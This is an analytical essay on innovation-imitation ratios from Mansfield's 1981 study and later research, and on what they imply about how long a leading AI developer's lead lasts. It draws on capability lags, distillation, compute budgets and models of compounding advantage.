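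Mansfield's data on industrial robots suggest that late starters move faster, though the data cover the factories that used robots, not the firms that made them. He found that half of the major potential users in an industry took about 12 years to adopt robots in the United States and eight in Japan. Japan started later, so its firms could learn from experience abroad, which could explain the whole difference.

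If a rival starts work on launch day, the innovator's lead equals the time the rival needs to imitate the product, so Harabi's medians imply leads of ten months to two years. If the rival could start a year before launch and work just as fast, the innovator would have no lead on a typical unpatented innovation.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast knowledge spreads and finds much longer delays than Mansfield did. The usual lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. The two results are compatible, because a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and written it up.

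### How quickly copies reached the market

The Yale managers expected major innovations to take longer to duplicate, but records of actual copies are less consistent. Nishimura describes a 2003 study in which Lee, Smith and Grimm examined 82 new products in brewing, long-distance telephone service and personal computers. Rivals copied them 632 times, an average of almost eight times each. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, rivals copied the more radical products sooner and more often.

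Giachetti and Balzano (2026), in *Hold or hurry?*, found the opposite in mobile phones. They followed 156 innovations across 9,060 phone models from 1992 to 2019 and measured how many months each manufacturer took to adopt a feature that a rival had introduced. Manufacturers were slower to copy features that were new to phones than improvements to existing ones. They were also slower during the shifts from analogue to digital phones and from ordinary phones to smartphones, when it was unclear which designs would win. The evidence for this second effect was marginal in the simpler model (*p* = 0.057) but stronger in the full one (*p* = 0.006).

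These studies measure the time from one firm's launch to another's, which includes the time a rival spends deciding whether to copy. A radical product may take longer to duplicate but still be copied sooner if frightened rivals start at once. Lee and colleagues suggested fear of falling behind as one explanation for their result. The phone manufacturers, by contrast, seem to have waited when a product was novel.

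In 1995, Zander and Kogut tested an argument close to Mansfield's about know-how. If unwritten experience protects an innovator, rivals should be slower to copy innovations that are hard to write down or teach. Among 35 important Swedish innovations, according to Nishimura, knowledge that was easier to write down and teach spread faster inside the innovating firm, but rivals did not copy it significantly faster. With only 35 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Giachetti and Balzano cite the same study as evidence that rivals imitated faster when key staff joined them from the innovator, as one would expect if much of the know-how is in people's heads.

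### The missing evidence on software

None of these studies measures what it costs to copy software. The 1981 sample contained no software products, and the Yale survey covered only manufacturing. The phone study comes nearest, because its 156 innovations include software that manufacturers installed before sale. But it excludes apps that users download, and it leaves Apple's and BlackBerry's operating systems out of the measure of imitation speed because rivals could not license them. Most of the remaining features were available to any manufacturer, often for a fee, so their spread is weak evidence of how hard it would be to write a competing version from scratch.

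In the cost breakdown for American products, tooling and manufacturing start-up account for 40 percent of the cost of a manufactured product. Software needs almost none of either. If an imitator paid half of the innovator's R&D cost and the full cost of everything else, its cost ratio would be about 0.79 for the average manufactured product. Without the two manufacturing stages, R&D would rise from 43 to 72 percent of the total cost, and the ratio would fall to about 0.64. Savings on R&D should therefore lower the cost ratio more in software than in the industries that Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied, unless software is harder to work out from the finished product.

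## What the ratios say about an AI developer's lead

How long the leading AI developer stays ahead depends partly on how fast others can copy its work. The 1981 study seems to have had little influence on writing about AI strategy, though it looks like a natural source for an estimate of that speed. None of the works on AI discussed here uses the study's numbers.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, could have used these ratios. It models whether an early lead in advanced AI lasts, which requires a rate at which a follower closes the technology gap. The report doesn't mention Mansfield in its discussion of this rate or in its reference list. Sytsma relies instead on estimates of how fast technical knowledge becomes obsolete, typically 15 percent a year, and allows for at most 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, a gap would take 2.3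 years to halve if nothing else affected it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of an agreement to pause AI development. In it, the follower closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, which would halve the gap in 6.5 months. Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's and Sytsma's rates differ by a factor of four, perhaps partly because Sytsma's gap covers the technology of a whole economy. Neither rate comes from measurements of AI developers copying each other.

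*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to the question behind the 1981 study. A footnote applies Arrow's argument to AI developers whose rivals could copy them instead of running their own experiments.

### Why faster copying may not close the gap

Even if copying takes 70 percent as long as inventing, the average in the 1981 paper, that doesn't mean a follower will gain on the leader with every model it copies until the lead disappears.

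Suppose a leader takes 12 months to develop each model and starts on the next one as soon as it launches the last. A follower starts copying each model on launch day and finishes 8.4 months later. It then has nothing new to copy for 3.6 months, until the next launch. It lags by 8.4 months on every model, however many it copies. To get closer, it has to start before the launch or spend the spare 3.6 months on its own research, where it no longer has the advantage of a finished model to copy.

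Gan's model leads to a similar result when progress is continuous. Let the leader advance at speed *ν* and the follower's own research at speed *a*, and let the follower absorb a share *δ* of the gap each month. The gap then settles at

(*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

If the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month and *δ* is 0.1, the gap settles at 8 units, or eight months of the leader's progress. A larger gap would speed the follower up by giving it more to learn from, and a smaller one would slow it down. The follower overtakes the leader only if the leader's monthly progress falls below what the follower's own research adds.

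If AI makes research ten times faster for both companies and the time ratio stays at 0.70, the leader launches a model every 1.2 months and the follower's lag drops to 0.84 months, or about 25 days. The follower is still 70 percent of a model generation behind, so it is no closer to the leader competitively. But a government that needs months to respond to a new model has less time before the follower matches it.

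### Could a short lead be decisive?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a lead of a few months could be enough for one AI project to take over the world. The argument starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it at several points in the last 300 years. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls to between 0.3 and 3 years, and technology companies often have leads that long.

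The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more.

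Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The original had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose two projects each make one discovery a month and the leader is six months, or six discoveries, ahead. What happens when research becomes ten times faster depends on the cause:

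| Cause of the speed-up | Lead in discoveries | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Public research that helps both projects at once | 6 | 0.6 months |
| Each project's own secret discoveries | 60 | 6 months |

In the second row, the follower speeds up six months after the leader did, so its delay stays the same while each month brings more progress. The 2019 argument depended on something like this. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in time shrinks rapidly as progress accelerates. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as extending one to 30 years was in the twentieth century.

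Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument supports something close to the opposite of the original, but thought that a company that started out doing 30 percent of the important research would probably still gain a decisive advantage. When a reader asked whether the lead in discoveries might matter more than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called the model "a bit janky". If the lead in discoveries matters more, a public speed-up doesn't weaken the leader, but it doesn't make an ordinary lead decisive either. Sytsma cites the 2019 argument but not the correction.

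### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure an AI developer's lead by its rivals' capability lag, the time a follower's model takes to match an earlier leading model's performance. Epoch AI calculates this lag with an index that combines scores on many tests. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has also found an average lag of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

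The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated the lag for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The answer depended heavily on the index:

| Comparison | Index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Epoch | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Epoch | 4 on average |
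| Kimi K3 and American models (scaling01) | Epoch | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 and American models (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Kimi K3 was strong at these but did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on difficult mathematics. The Epoch figure is therefore the better guide to overall ability, though it rests on a preliminary score. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July.

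Score gaps can be misleading without a time scale. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, which could represent a few weeks of progress or many months. The open-weight models were an average of 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also reports that the leading models had improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take seven months, not four. Either progress has recently been faster or large jumps between releases distort the comparison.

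China's lag behind the United States has varied but not disappeared, as one would expect if followers mostly copy each new generation. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, describes a similar pattern on a leaderboard, with the two countries improving at about the same rate, six to nine months apart. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, could extend the lag to nine months.

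A capability lag can't be converted into a time ratio. If the leader took ten months to develop a model and the follower started copying it on launch day with a time ratio of 0.70, the follower would be seven months behind. The lag would be the same if the follower copied nothing and did the same research at the same speed, but started seven months later.

The lag also differs from the time a follower needs to catch up. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the usual measure. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The follower takes 12 months to cover what the leader covered in six, a time ratio of 2.0. If the follower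 has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, a ratio of 0.73. This second ratio is close to the 1981 average by coincidence, since Gan assumed the inputs, but the difference between the two ratios shows how strongly the result could depend on the follower's resources.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The full version followed on 5 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, about four months after the preview and six and a half weeks after the full version.

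To calculate a time ratio, one also needs the dates when the two companies began their research. The table uses the preview as o1's launch and shows how much these dates matter:

| When OpenAI began | DeepSeek began at the preview | DeepSeek began six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the preview | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 24 months before the preview | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The four-month lag is consistent with either a very fast copy or a project that took nearly as long as the original. DeepSeek might also have begun without knowing about OpenAI's work, in which case part of its project was not imitation.

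The cost ratio is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This gives a ratio of 0.10 for the training runs, but it leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, and the two companies may have paid different prices for computing. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost exaggerated.

Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, the basic idea was easy to copy once a capable company knew it worked. But under the 1981 definition, imitation time ends when a product goes on sale, and a working experiment is far from a product ready for sale.

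An earlier case has better evidence about performance. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but few of the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Whether it counts as a comparable product depends on how much the roughly ten-point difference matters.

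### What makes AI models easier or harder to copy

AI researchers publish many of their methods and often change employers, which should make imitation cheaper. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much more than leaders, because the largest developers also read published work and can hire from smaller rivals. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

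Distillation helps followers more clearly. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though the follower still has to do some of the training by trial and error.

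A company needs access to a model before it can distil it. Distillation may therefore shorten imitation time without allowing an earlier start, unlike a leak during development. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models and regards the practice as an attack. The 1981 ratios cover only legal imitation, so they may not apply to distillation that breaks a developer's rules.

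In the 1981 study, a large research share lowered the cost ratio. AI developers spend most of their computing power on experiments. Suppose research is 70 percent of the cost of a new model. If an imitator paid 22 percent of the innovator's research cost and 90 percent of everything else, as in the earlier illustration, its cost ratio would be 0.42. But imitators may not be able to skip that much research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If an imitator had to repeat 60 percent of the research, its cost ratio would be 0.69, slightly above the 1981 average.

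A follower probably runs some of those experiments to learn what the leader hasn't published, such as which methods fail in large training runs. Even a follower that knew everything the leader knew would have to pay for computing power and train its own model, which might take three months. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A cost ratio of 0.42 doesn't much help a company that can't afford 42 percent of the leader's budget. Epoch AI concludes that copying and distillation probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

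Leading developers can also withhold their best models from the public. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch, according to scaling01. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with a similar estimated score, in June. A lag calculated from Fable 5's release would leave out about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead, assuming the February version was as capable as the Mythos Preview version it launched.

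These influences seem more likely to lower the cost ratio than to remove the lag. Followers can avoid some of the leader's mistakes and train on the outputs of its models, but they need many chips and often have to wait for the leader to release a model.

### When a lead compounds

Sytsma's model describes how a lead could grow even though rivals keep copying. It compares two economies, a leader and a follower, by the quality of their AI technology and by how widely they use it. With plentiful hardware, and once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

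change in quality gap = *λₓ* × quality gap + *β* × use gap

change in use gap = *ρ* × quality gap + *λ_z* × use gap

*λₓ* and *λ_z* are negative if gaps tend to close, for instance through imitation. *β* is how much a developer learns from the use of its AI, and *ρ* is how much use increases when the technology improves. If both *λ* terms are negative, the lead erodes when *λₓλ_z* is greater than *βρ* and compounds when it is smaller.

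For example, if both *λ* terms are −0.20, their product is 0.04. The lead erodes if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because their product, 0.01, is smaller than 0.04, and it compounds if they are both 0.3, because 0.09 is larger. Imitation is equally fast in both cases, but in the second the leader gains from use faster than the follower catches up. If *λₓ* is positive, because AI improves AI faster than rivals can copy the results, the lead compounds whatever the other values are.

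A chip shortage limits the leader's growth, but it can also keep a poorer follower from catching up. A richer leader can buy more of the available chips, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead eroded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of these extreme cases had a positive *λₓ*. Extending the head start from three months to 24 hardly changed how often the lead eroded, but with fast investment it raised the share of extreme outcomes from 46 to 62 percent.

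The proportions mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. In the others, *β* and *ρ* ranged from 0 to 1, so their product averaged 0.25, while *λₓλ_z* could never exceed 0.11. Most of those leads would also compound if hardware were plentiful. Sytsma presents the results as an exploration of possible mechanisms, not a forecast.

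Imitation also affects the upper limit of 0.50. Sytsma calculated this limit by assuming that AI makes software research four times faster for the leader and that a quarter of the extra progress stays out of rivals' reach. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.21, and *λₓ* would be positive in about 41 percent of simulations. We can't get this fraction from the 1981 time ratio, which measures how long a finished product takes to copy, not how much of a company's research stays private.

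The model also assumes that AI can do all human work, that people keep control of it and that the rates never change. A lead can still compound when the first assumption is relaxed, as an appendix shows. The assumption of constant rates matters more for imitation, because a follower might catch up faster when it has more to copy.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by a roughly stable amount of time, so the American lead doesn't yet seem to be compounding. That could change as AI does more of the research, since leading developers can run more copies of the best models on their own projects. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this advantage perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected it to grow within a few years.
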